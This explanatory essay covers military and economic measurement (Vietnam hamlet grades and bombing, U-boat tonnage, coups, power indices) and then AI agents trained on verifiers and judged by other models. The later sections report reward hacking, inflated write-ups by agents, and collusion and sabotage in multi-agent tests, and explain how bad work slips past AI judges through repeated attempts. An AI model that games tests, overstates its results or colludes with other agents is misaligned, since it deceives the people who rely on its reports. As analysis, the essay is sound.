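Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, write that American body counts in the Vietnam War were inflated and mixed civilians with fighters. In 1970 the army's general counsel looked into whether the body count encouraged troops to break the rules on when they could fire, and found "a certain inescapable logic" in the accusation. When Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, later surveyed generals who had commanded in Vietnam, only 2 percent thought the count was a valid way to measure progress.

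Even an honest body count would have supplied only one of the two numbers needed to measure progress. The other was the enemy's strength, which the Americans estimated in a separate reporting system called the "order of battle". *U.S. progress reports for the Vietnam War, 1967-1968* (Travis, 1990) examines this system and one other. In 1967 the military command estimated enemy strength at just under 300,000, while CIA analysts, who wanted to include part-time militia, estimated more than 100,000 above that. An error that large would hide a monthly change of a few thousand.

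### How a hamlet got its grade

South Vietnam had earlier moved many villagers into fortified "strategic hamlets" that officials could count and watch. From 1967, the Hamlet Evaluation System graded hamlets wherever they were, from A (very secure) to E (very insecure). *Computing Counterinsurgency* (Feichtinger, 2022) describes the system as a population database combined with monthly surveys.

At first American district advisers chose the grades themselves. Two studies in 1968 found that the grades did not always match conditions, so the government hired a defence consulting firm to write a formula based on 169 questions about security, politics and the economy. The advisers worked with South Vietnamese officials to gather the answers, visiting hamlets and interviewing people. Belcher calls the advisers "embodied sensors" in *Sensing, Territory, Population*.

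The formula sorted most of the questions into 19 groups. For each group, the computer started with all five grades equally likely, which gave an average score of 3 on a scale from 1 (E) to 5 (A). Each answer then changed those probabilities. Suppose the designers think an A hamlet has a 90 percent chance of going a month without a Viet Cong attack, a B hamlet 80 percent, a C 60, a D 40 and an E 20. After a month without an attack, the chance that the hamlet is an A rises from 20 to 31 percent, the chance that it is an E falls from 20 to 7 percent, and the average score rises from 3 to about 3.6.

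The computer rounded each group's score to a whole number and combined the rounded scores, two or three at a time, until it had one grade. Rounding could give two nearly identical hamlets different grades. A hamlet with scores of 4.7 and 4.49 got a B, because the scores became 5 and 4 and the rule for pairs was to average them and round down. A hamlet with 4.7 and 4.5 got an A, because both scores rounded to 5.

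David Donovan, a former adviser and one of the system's many critics, wrote that overworked officers filled in the forms hastily or delegated them, and raised the scores over time to feign progress. Hunt, in *New Directions*, reports that the Nixon White House found the results vague and ambiguous. Dell and Querubin think the data are noisy but reasonable. Scores tended to fall in the period they studied, which doesn't fit Donovan's claim that they steadily rose, and large changes in the score accompanied real changes in security. The percentages in the formula were also secret, so an adviser could give an overly favorable answer but could not aim for a particular threshold.

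### What the bombing did

Air force planners used the grades, among other information, to decide where to bomb. They planned more than half of air attacks in South Vietnam without real-time intelligence, and a poor grade made a hamlet more likely to be bombed. Dell and Querubin compared hamlets just below a rounding threshold with hamlets just above it. The two groups had similar histories of bombing and attacks and were alike in nearly every other way, so which side of the threshold a hamlet fell on was close to random.

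In the next quarter, the share of months with air or artillery strikes near populated areas was 5.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below a threshold than for those just above it, against an average of 28 percent. The threshold made no difference during a trial in 1969, when the computer calculated grades but nobody sent them to the planners. A lower grade also did not immediately bring in more ground troops, so later differences between the two groups probably came from the strikes.

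Dell and Querubin estimated the effect of increasing strikes on a hamlet from none to the average, which was strikes in 26 percent of the months up to the American withdrawal in 1973.

| Outcome | Average in the sample | Effect of average bombing |
|---|---|---|
| Village has an active Viet Cong guerrilla squad | 38% | 27 points higher |
| Viet Cong political organisation is active | 25% | 25 points higher |
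| Armed Viet Cong are present | 19% | 15 points higher |
| Viet Cong attack local forces, officials or civilians | 16% | 9 points higher |
| Local government collects taxes systematically | 70% | 25 points lower |
| Village committee has all its posts filled | 84% | 21 points lower |
| Children have access to a primary school | 88% | 16 points lower |
| People take part in non-communist civic groups | 29% | 13 points lower |

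Bombing strengthened the insurgents and weakened the government it was meant to help. The guerrilla squads consisted of local people, so the increase in insurgent strength was not just fighters moving in from elsewhere, and it was not offset by greater safety in nearby villages. Few peasants, if any, moved to the cities, although some American strategists had hoped bombing would drive them there, where the government could control them.

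The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. The margin of error for the guerrilla squad estimate, for example, runs from about 5 points to about 49. That estimate also applies only to hamlets that planners bombed because of a marginal grade, not to places where they had good intelligence about a target. Bombardment doesn't backfire everywhere, since Jason Lyall found that random Russian shelling of Chechen villages reduced insurgent attacks. Most of the outcomes in the table come from the hamlet survey itself, but military records and opinion polls show effects in the same direction.

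Bombing made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its next score and made further bombing more likely. The grades recorded the damage fairly well, but the planners used them to pick targets, not to assess the strikes. Comparing bombed and unbombed hamlets could easily have misled them anyway, because they targeted places that were already less secure. A fair comparison required the unrounded scores, which the computer never printed. Dell and Querubin reconstructed them from data tapes that survived because of a lawsuit against IBM.

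The air force favoured counting flights and the tonnage of bombs, which went up however badly the bombing worked. The US Army favoured ammunition fired and the ratio of enemy to American deaths. The Marines, who commanded the northernmost region, put more effort into schools, clinics and small units living in villages, and mostly counted those efforts. Dell and Querubin compared about 300 hamlets near the boundary between the two commands. On the Marines' side, the Viet Cong attacked less and had an armed presence less often. Over a wider area, people in the Marines' region were also 16 points more likely to say they liked Americans. Since the Marines also mostly counted what they did rather than what it achieved, the difference probably reflects better methods more than better measurement.

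### Tons of shipping

Britain depended on imports, and the German navy was too weak to defeat the Royal Navy in battle. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats (submarines), planned to sink merchant ships faster than the Allies could build them. *Commander in Chief of the Kriegsmarine*, a record of his meetings with Hitler, reports that he told Hitler in May 1942 that U-boats should go wherever they could sink the most ships for the fewest losses. He treated British and American shipping as one pool, so sinking a ship off Florida also reduced the shipping available to supply Britain.

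Dönitz measured shipping in gross register tons, a unit of a ship's volume. Every month he worked out how many tons the average U-boat sank per day at sea. The figure rose from 209 in January 1942, when the boats first attacked off the American coast, to 412 in April, so he kept them there. He also used it to compare deployments. By his reckoning, ten boats at sea off Norway would have sunk 120,000 tons a month in the Atlantic, at 400 tons a day each.

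U-boat captains had to guess a ship's size through a periscope, but headquarters could partly check their guesses against ships' distress calls. U-boat Archive's *F.d.U./B.d.U.'S War Log*, the command's diary for April 1942, records that one captain reported sinking a ship of about 11,370 tons. The staff matched his report to a distress call from the *Ulysses* and credited him with 14,647 tons.

Dönitz even included the enemy's response in his calculations. Using the highest Allied building targets he knew of, he expected 8.2 million tons of new ships in 1942, which meant sinking about 700,000 tons a month to offset them. Germany, Italy and Japan together were already sinking that much. But he expected 10.4 million tons in 1943, which meant sinking nearly 870,000 a month. In their best month of the war, November 1942, the U-boats sank 768,732 tons, according to HistoryNet. Allied yards then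 built about 14 million tons in 1943, more than the targets in their own propaganda.

The daily average was a good guide to where the hunting was easiest, but it could not show that Dönitz would run out of easy places. He did expect American defences to improve. The Allies sank 21 U-boats in the first half of 1942 and 65 in the second. In May 1943 he lost about 40 and withdrew from the North Atlantic. Total sinkings had risen because he had more boats. In *The Conduct of the War at Sea*, an essay written for his captors, Doenitz (1946) admitted that the average boat had sunk only about a tenth as much per day in 1942 as in 1940.

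Historians disagree about whether tonnage was the right measure. HistoryNet calls Dönitz "a straight numbers man" who neglected technology, and considers earlier historians' praise of him too generous. Even in late 1942, more than 60 percent of convoys crossed the Atlantic without losing a ship. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Hell's Highway* is more sympathetic to the strategy, since attacking merchant ships was Germany's only effective way to contest the sea.

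Dönitz's method counted an empty freighter in the Caribbean for as much as one full of tanks, and critics then and since have argued that the U-boats should have concentrated on cargoes bound for Britain. The method can be defended, because sinking a ship that makes five loaded crossings a year destroys only one cargo but deprives the Allies of five a year until they replace it. Dönitz also argued for sinking tankers in particular, because American shipyards needed the oil. But the Allies could replace the ships in a long war, and the cargoes mattered more in a short one. It is still doubtful that a campaign against Britain's cargoes would have worked, since the convoys carrying them had the strongest escorts.

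The count of tonnage sunk also left out delay, although a freighter waiting in port for an escort delivers nothing. CIMSEC, a maritime security think tank, argues that German surface warships may have cut British imports far more effectively than U-boats did, by holding up convoys.

### Coups and expectations

A coup can be over before anyone has time to collect statistics. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh draws on 300 hours of interviews with participants and a list of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. He argues that a coup is a coordination game, a situation in which each person's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do. Most officers want to end up on the winning side and avoid a battle within their own army. The plotters therefore try to look as if they have already won, typically by seizing the main radio station and announcing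 that they are in control. If enough officers believe the announcement, nobody resists and the plotters take control.

In a hypothetical coup, 10 of 100 commanders are in the plot, 10 will defend the government whatever happens, and 80 will join whichever side they expect to win. A convincing broadcast by the plotters gives them a majority of 90 to 10, while an unconvincing one leaves them outnumbered 90 to 10. A perfect survey of the commanders' political views the day before would have produced the same results in both cases. Asking them which side they expected to win would be more useful, but it would expose the plot, and many of them would not know until they heard the broadcast.

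Counting soldiers is a poor guide to whether a coup will succeed, for the same reason. In Ghana in April 1967, a lieutenant with about 120 men captured the radio station and came close to overthrowing the government. The Soviet plotters of August 1991 included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, and had tanks in Moscow, but their coup collapsed in three days. They had left Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, free to denounce them, and state television showed him doing so from on top of a tank.

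Some of what determines a coup's outcome is visible within hours, such as who is broadcasting and which units have refused an order. Rank also helps predict the outcome, because generals succeed more often than junior officers, and junior officers more often than ordinary soldiers. But everyone else in the army is watching the same signs, and a single defection can change what they all expect. Singh's theory also risks being circular if the only evidence that officers expected a coup to succeed is that it did. His interviews help with this, although people may wrongly remember expecting what happened.

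The outcome of a coup is easy to check. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, whose list of coups many researchers use, count an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. This is a clearer test than anyone had in Vietnam, but plotters rarely get to try again and use what they learned.

### Gross and net power

Scholars have also tried to measure the power of whole countries over longer periods. The best-known index, the Composite Index of National Capability, averages a country's shares of the world's population, city dwellers, iron and steel output, energy use, military spending and soldiers. In *The Power of Nations* (2018), the political scientist Michael Beckley objects that such indices add up a country's resources without subtracting what it needs to feed, police and protect its own people.

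Beckley suggests multiplying a country's gross domestic product (GDP) by its GDP per person as a rough net measure of power. Suppose one country has a billion people who produce $1,000 each, and another has 50 million who produce $20,000 each. Both have a GDP of $1 trillion, but the measure makes the second country 20 times as powerful. If bare survival costs $800 a person, the first has $200 billion to spare and the second has $960 billion, nearly five times as much. The measure ranks the two countries correctly, but the ratio it gives shouldn't be taken literally.

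Beckley found that his measure identified the winners of wars and disputes involving great powers over the past 200 years more accurately than GDP or the composite index. It also improved the statistical fit of most of the recent studies he re-ran. Gross measures are especially inaccurate for large, poor countries. China had a bigger economy than Britain when Britain defeated it in the First Opium War. The composite index, which credits a country for every ton of steel, has the same flaw as a production plan set in tons. It ranked the Soviet Union ahead of the United States in the 1980s, shortly before the Soviet Union collapsed.

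This is evidence that power is partly measurable, but the evidence has limits. Countries tend to avoid wars they clearly expect to lose, so the wars on record are not a fair sample of all possible contests. Any of these measures would also have put the United States far ahead of North Vietnam, and none includes how long each side was willing to fight.

### Winning with bad numbers

Armies can count their own bombs and boats most reliably, but they can't tell from those counts what the weapons achieve. Outcomes such as ships sunk are closer to the aim but harder to verify. To judge progress, a commander also has to compare those outcomes with the losses the opponent can replace and is willing to endure. Dönitz came closer to doing this than the generals who relied on the body count, but he still underestimated how quickly Allied shipyards could replace the ships he sank.

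A side can measure badly and still win, because it only has to beat its opponent. On 15 September 1940, during the Battle of Britain, the Royal Air Force claimed to have shot down 185 German aircraft, but the true number was about 60. German intelligence made a worse mistake in believing that the British were nearly out of fighters.

When Vietnam's communist leaders attacked cities across the South at the Tet holiday in early 1968, they expected the population to rise up and join them. It didn't, and they lost tens of thousands of soldiers. By the body count, Tet was a large American victory. But Americans had been hearing that the war was going well, and the scale of the attack badly damaged their confidence in the government. Within about two months, President Johnson had restricted the bombing of North Vietnam, offered talks and announced that he would not run again.

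## What AI agents achieve with and without a reliable check

AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, could be much better at countable work than at other work, even if their leader never sets a target. Developers train these systems by rewarding results, and much of that training rewards only what a program can check. Unlike the advisers who graded hamlets and the managers who chased tonnage, agents have no careers to protect, so a large group of them might otherwise escape the limit on what a commander can get out of people.

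### Training on a verifier

A verifier is a program or procedure that checks, reliably and with little effort, whether an AI system's output is correct. For a maths problem with a known answer, the verifier can be a few lines of code that give a reward of 1 if the system's final answer matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't.

In one common training method, the model tries the same problem several times. If it gets two of eight attempts right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. Training makes the steps in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these differences. If all eight attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

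Checking takes almost no effort, so a developer can repeat this millions of times. A wedding speech has no answer key, so developers can't check one this way. They usually rely instead on a reward model, a second AI model trained on a large set of human preferences to predict which answers people will like.

Developers often use both kinds of reward, but on different questions, which makes it hard to tell what each contributes. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) separated the effects by training copies of one small model on 5,000 questions each, varying only the type of question and the type of reward. In the table, MATH500 is a set of maths problems, while AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are open-ended tests scored by how often another AI model picks the trained model's answer over an older model's.

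| Questions and reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths, verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Many subjects, verifier | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Maths, learned judge | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects, learned judge | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Open-ended chat, learned judge | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training against a verifier improved open-ended answers a good deal, but scores on AlpacaEval 2 stalled at about 30, even for another model trained on 46 times as many questions. The learned judge doubled that score when the questions were open-ended. It made little difference on maths questions, presumably because little besides correctness makes an answer to a competition problem good or bad.

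The chat training also nearly matched the verifier on maths, without using an answer key. The results showed hardly any of the trade-off between the two kinds of work that one would expect from the multitask model.

The open-ended scores depend heavily on the judge. When Yin and colleagues had a different company's model judge the same answers, the best AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 61.2 to 21.9, and the two verifier-trained models fell to 8.9 and 11.4. The order stayed the same, so the scores seem fairly reliable for ranking models but a poor measure of how good each one is. The tested models were also small and gave single replies, which is very different from a month's work by a team of agents.

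### Two enormous proofs

Mathematics has the best verifiers. People or AI systems can write a proof in a language called Lean precisely enough for a computer to check every step.

The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles totaling some 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce a complete 43.1-million-line version of the proof in Lean. The work turned up 34 noteworthy problems in the published arguments, the most serious of which required a different route through part of the proof. People contributed a lot to the project. The project page by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, lists 31 contributors, and the agents started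 from a blueprint.

Formalising Fermat's Last Theorem took less human direction. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. In August 2026 dozens of agents at the AI company Anthropic wrote a full Lean proof in 11 days, with one researcher giving occasional instructions such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". Anthropic later repeated the job with a newer model and 1,000 agents (Martin, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, 2026). This took 30 hours, according to Anthropic's announcement of the model, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The model and tools had changed, so the two runs don't show how much the extra agents helped.

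A verifier matters so much in this work because the first proof contains 29,500 intermediate theorems. Suppose agents get each one right 99.9 percent of the time. Without a check, the chance that all of them are right is 0.999²⁹⁵⁰⁰, which is less than one in a trillion. With a perfect check, the agents simply redo the failures, and need only about 30 extra attempts in total. (Mathematicians manage without such a check partly because they can often repair an error, as Axiom's agents did.)

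But the check wasn't enough by itself. Anthropic's first attempts at Fermat also used Lean, but they failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together well. The run succeeded after the team moved to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia group involved, describes it as a single tree of statements linked by proofs. An agent could see which theorems the project still needed and prove one, which other agents could then build on. Passing a check therefore brought the whole project closer to its goal, which the N1's separate engine tests could not guarantee.

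Even Lean checks only what someone asks it to check, so an agent could prove a slightly different theorem, add a convenient assumption or leave a placeholder where a hard step should be. Anthropic guarded against all three. A program confirmed that the theorem's wording matched the standard version, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the proof contains no placeholders and assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. These checks are easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, which takes one line to state even though its proof is 13 million lines long. The classification of finite simple groups is harder to check this way because its statement has to define 26 exceptional groups and several infinite families before anyone can prove that the list is complete.

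Both teams also had a published human proof to follow, just as the builders of the first Soviet bomb had an American design. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, says in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a lot about formalisation. However, Anthropic notes that AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis has produced new mathematics, so existing proofs can't explain everything AI has done in the field.

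### Work that people have to judge

Agents do much worse at research that has no such verifier. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions whose answers had not been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two questions are a very small sample, but this pattern is what one would expect if training had favoured the parts of research that a program can test.

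Epoch AI (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. The goal was fully measurable, since an experiment shows how much a method helps, although this result often appears beside other failures at open-ended work. The models lacked a good idea, or a cheap way to tell early which ideas were promising. The result is closer to the Soviet microchip, which was easy to test but hard to make. The models' write-ups also overstated what they had achieved, so a leader who read only those would have been misled.

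Judging research ideas may be harder for AI than carrying them out. In *TASTE* (2026), by Baig, Joren and Benton, models had to pick the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60 percent of the time, against an estimated 77 percent for humans. Random guessing would score 60 percent or more on 92 pairs about 4 percent of the time, and the best of several models is more likely to reach that score by luck. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026) and found that newer models scored at or below chance. General progress in AI doesn't seem to be solving this problem quickly. But experts disagree among themselves on nearly a quarter of the pairs, so the standard itself is not very reliable.

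Outsiders often can't check agents' research. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 automated research systems. They found released code for 83 percent of the systems, but the records needed to reproduce a run for only 38 percent. Only 38 percent had a reported method for checking whether a finding was new. Nine could run the whole cycle of experiment and revision by themselves, but an outside test confirmed the results along the way in only one of those, which predates agents built on language models.

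Results from freelance work suggest the opposite. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often judges rate the result at least as good as a professional's. These projects resemble the work that command economies did worst, because the product has to suit a particular customer. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when the index was introduced. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent, as Anthropic reported at the model's release, while two other leading models were at about 21 percent.

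That rise shows that AI agents can also succeed at work without an answer key. Its cause is unclear, and might be learned judges, better tools or generally more capable models. A freelance project also comes with a written brief, so the customer has already solved a large part of Hayek's problem by working out what to ask for. A leader who gave Fable 5.2 a thousand such projects could expect about 590 to fall short, and would have to inspect the work to find out which ones.

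### If the copies want the same thing

Copies of one AI system have had the same training, so they may well have the same goals. If their leader shares those goals, the conflict of goals behind the multitask problem disappears.

The Fermat project offers some support for the idea that Anthropic's agents were working to finish the project and not to raise the number of theorems. They proved 30,300 theorems and used 97 percent of them in the final proof, whereas a Soviet factory with a target for the number of theorems would have proved thousands of trivial ones. However, the agents could also see from the tree of statements which theorems the project needed.

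Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports less encouraging results. Tests on groups of agents that all ran on Claude, the company's AI model, produced coordination failures, collusion and sabotage. Agents worked well together when one could use another as a tool, giving it a clear request and getting back a clear result. They did much worse as long-lived equals with their own goals and no hierarchy. So running on the same model doesn't guarantee cooperation, at least once agents have different jobs. This is less of a problem for a command economy of copies than for a free association of them, because a command economy has a hierarchy and consists largely of clear requests.

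The copies might also share the wrong aim. A system trained on verifiers may have learned to pass checks, which is slightly different from doing the work. For example, an agent that has to make a program pass its tests can write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. Researchers call this reward hacking, and Anthropic lists it among the known weaknesses of current agents. A thousand copies with this habit would agree with each other completely and still give their leader a program that fails in use, because their agreement would not remove the conflict between the leader's aim and what they learned in training.

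Even a thousand devoted copies would need to know which of them was doing what, as the first attempts at Fermat showed.

### Cheap judges and what gets past them

The Soviet army needed 20,000 inspectors and their staff to check its weapons. AI could make inspection far cheaper, and a factory director could not bribe an AI inspector with a flat. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) that it reads and $40 per million that it writes. Reading a report of 20,000 tokens, about one or two short book chapters, and writing a verdict of 1,000 tokens would cost 20 cents. A leader could have 100,000 such reports inspected for $20,000.

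Developers already use judges of this kind for training. In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to build small web applications, which have no single right answer. People, with some help from a language model, listed what each application should do, such as opening a panel when the user clicks a button. An AI judge then gave a reward of 0 for invalid code, 0.1 for code that would fail when run, and between 0.2 and 1 for working applications, depending on which requirements they broke and how badly. The judge also marked the lines of code that seemed responsible for each fault.

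On the harder of two tests, the share of applications that passed rose by 14.4 percentage points, to 41.25 percent. The lists gave the judge something definite to compare the product with, as uniform drawings did for inspectors in Soviet arms factories. They also had the same weakness, since the model was not penalized for a fault that nobody had listed. The judge also worked out what an application would do by reading its code, without running it.

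A judge's approval is least reliable on the hardest tasks, where a leader needs it most, because less of the work submitted is good. Suppose a judge accepts 90 percent of good work and 10 percent of bad work. If 500 of 1,000 pieces are good, it accepts 450 good pieces and 50 bad ones, so 90 percent of what it accepts is good. If the task is so hard that only 50 of the 1,000 are good, the same judge accepts 45 good pieces and 95 bad ones, so only 32 percent of what it accepts is good.

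Agents can also keep trying, as the Tula factory did when it offered its carbines to the inspectors nearly eight times each. If each new version of a bad piece of work has a 10 percent chance of getting past the judge, at least one of eight versions will get past it 57 percent of the time. Training makes this worse because it rewards whatever got through, which teaches the model to exploit the judge's mistakes. Lean avoids this problem because it rejects false proofs no matter how many an agent submits.

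If two judges each accept 10 percent of bad work and their mistakes are independent, only 1 percent gets past both. If the second judge is a copy of the first, it may accept the same bad work, and the figure stays at 10 percent. If the judge is also a copy of the worker, it may share the misunderstanding that caused the fault. Anthropic warns that quirks harmless in one agent might compound across many. Human inspectors also have blind spots, but 20,000 people are unlikely to have all the same ones.

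To address this, the leader can use judges from different developers, as Yin and colleagues did when they checked their scores, or slip in faulty work to see whether the judge notices. Both require someone who already knows what good work looks like. Plenty of people know this for web applications, but the *TASTE* results suggest that current AI judges, however cheap, would do little better than chance on research proposals.

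### Does AI answer Hayek?

Better judges would help a leader check results, but Hayek's argument was about knowing what to order. Acemoglu (2023) suggested that AI might have changed the terms of that argument. The idea reached a wider public in March 2026, when Thomas Edsall wrote in a newspaper column that AI "blasts a gaping hole in Hayek's thesis" (quoted in HotAir's *Could AI Undermine Hayek's Point About the Limits of Central Planning*).

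The paper behind the column, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), makes a more limited argument. It considers whether a headquarters or its local managers should own assets such as cafés. A manager can put effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes, but no contract can fully specify that effort. If she owns the café, she keeps some of the benefit even if she falls out with headquarters, so she tries harder. If headquarters owns all the cafés, it can coordinate them.

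Let *λ* be how many times more valuable her effort becomes when headquarters coordinates the cafés, and let *α* be the share of its value that she could get by herself. With two managers, central ownership is certain to be better if:

*λ > 1 + 3α*

If she could get 20 percent of the value alone, for instance, coordination has to make her effort more than 1.6 times as valuable.

Hayek's objection concerns the café manager's knowledge. If she can't pass it on, a café is useless to headquarters without her, and the managers should own the cafés. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI increasingly turns this knowledge into data that headquarters can copy. For example, a shopkeeper used to remember which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but that information is now in the sales records.

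Headquarters also has to be able to handle all this data. If there are *N* cafés and headquarters can keep track of only *K* of them, the condition becomes:

*λ > (N / K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))*

In an example with 101 cafés, *α* is still 20 percent and coordination doubles the value of effort. The condition fails if headquarters can follow only 10 cafés, because *λ* would have to be above 12. It holds once headquarters can follow 61. AI raises *K*, so Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect larger firms and less freedom for local managers. They allow for exceptions, such as rare situations with little data, decisions that can't wait for a distant signal, and events that no contract between machines could provide for in advance.

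The algebra gives the direction of the effect but little information about its size, because nobody has measured *λ* or *α* for a whole economy. It also assumes that headquarters can recognise a good result, which was true of the firms used as real examples. In the 1980s a computer at Mrs. Fields Cookies told each shop when to mix dough and when to give out samples, and Walmart's head office began choosing what each store would stock. Both firms could check their decisions against sales to customers who were free to shop elsewhere. Gosplan had no such check, because Soviet shoppers bought whatever they could find.

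In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on the paper, the economist Avi Goldfarb says he thinks the effect could be the opposite. He points out that much of a café chain's unwritten knowledge is at headquarters, in marketing and supply, while the local work is already in a manual. AI might give an independent café owner the skills of a head office. He also has doubts about using a model of firms to draw conclusions about command economies. Which effect is stronger probably depends on who gets the best AI, which the paper's model doesn't cover.

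A more basic objection is that some of the knowledge a planner needs doesn't exist yet. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* gives the example of the Walkman, which Sony launched in 1979 although its own surveys had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. People didn't know they wanted one until they could buy it, so no amount of data about their wishes would have revealed the demand. The essay also argues that data always reflects somebody's earlier decision about what to record, and that a system trained to maximise a score can't evaluate whether it is the right score.

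The Walkman shows the need for a test more than the need for decentralised decisions. Akio Morita, Sony's co-founder, pushed it through against the rest of his company, which was close to pure command. The market let him try, and sales at a real price then showed whether he was right. A planner with good AI could also launch a hundred unusual products and see which ones people bought. But the planner would need honest prices and customers who could refuse, and would have to drop failing products even when an important official had sponsored them. The Soviet reformers of 1965 wanted sales to guide the factories, but the ministries wouldn't give up control.

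Cosmos Institute is less convincing on what machines can't learn. Its main example is a bank manager who senses from a borrower's posture and speech that something is wrong, and it argues that more processing power would not give a machine this ability. It concedes that Michael Polanyi, the philosopher who developed the idea of knowledge we can't put into words, used driving as an example, and that cars now drive themselves, but it replies that driving is less ambiguous than dealing with people. That may be so, but freelance work is also done for people, and the share of freelance projects that AI can do as well as a professional has risen sixteenfold in about a year.

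One reader of the essay agreed with its conclusion but thought it held planning to too high a standard. In this reader's view, a perfect plan for a whole economy may be impossible, but a state with machine vision, sensor networks and language models could plan far more than any state does now, and do a lot of damage in the process.
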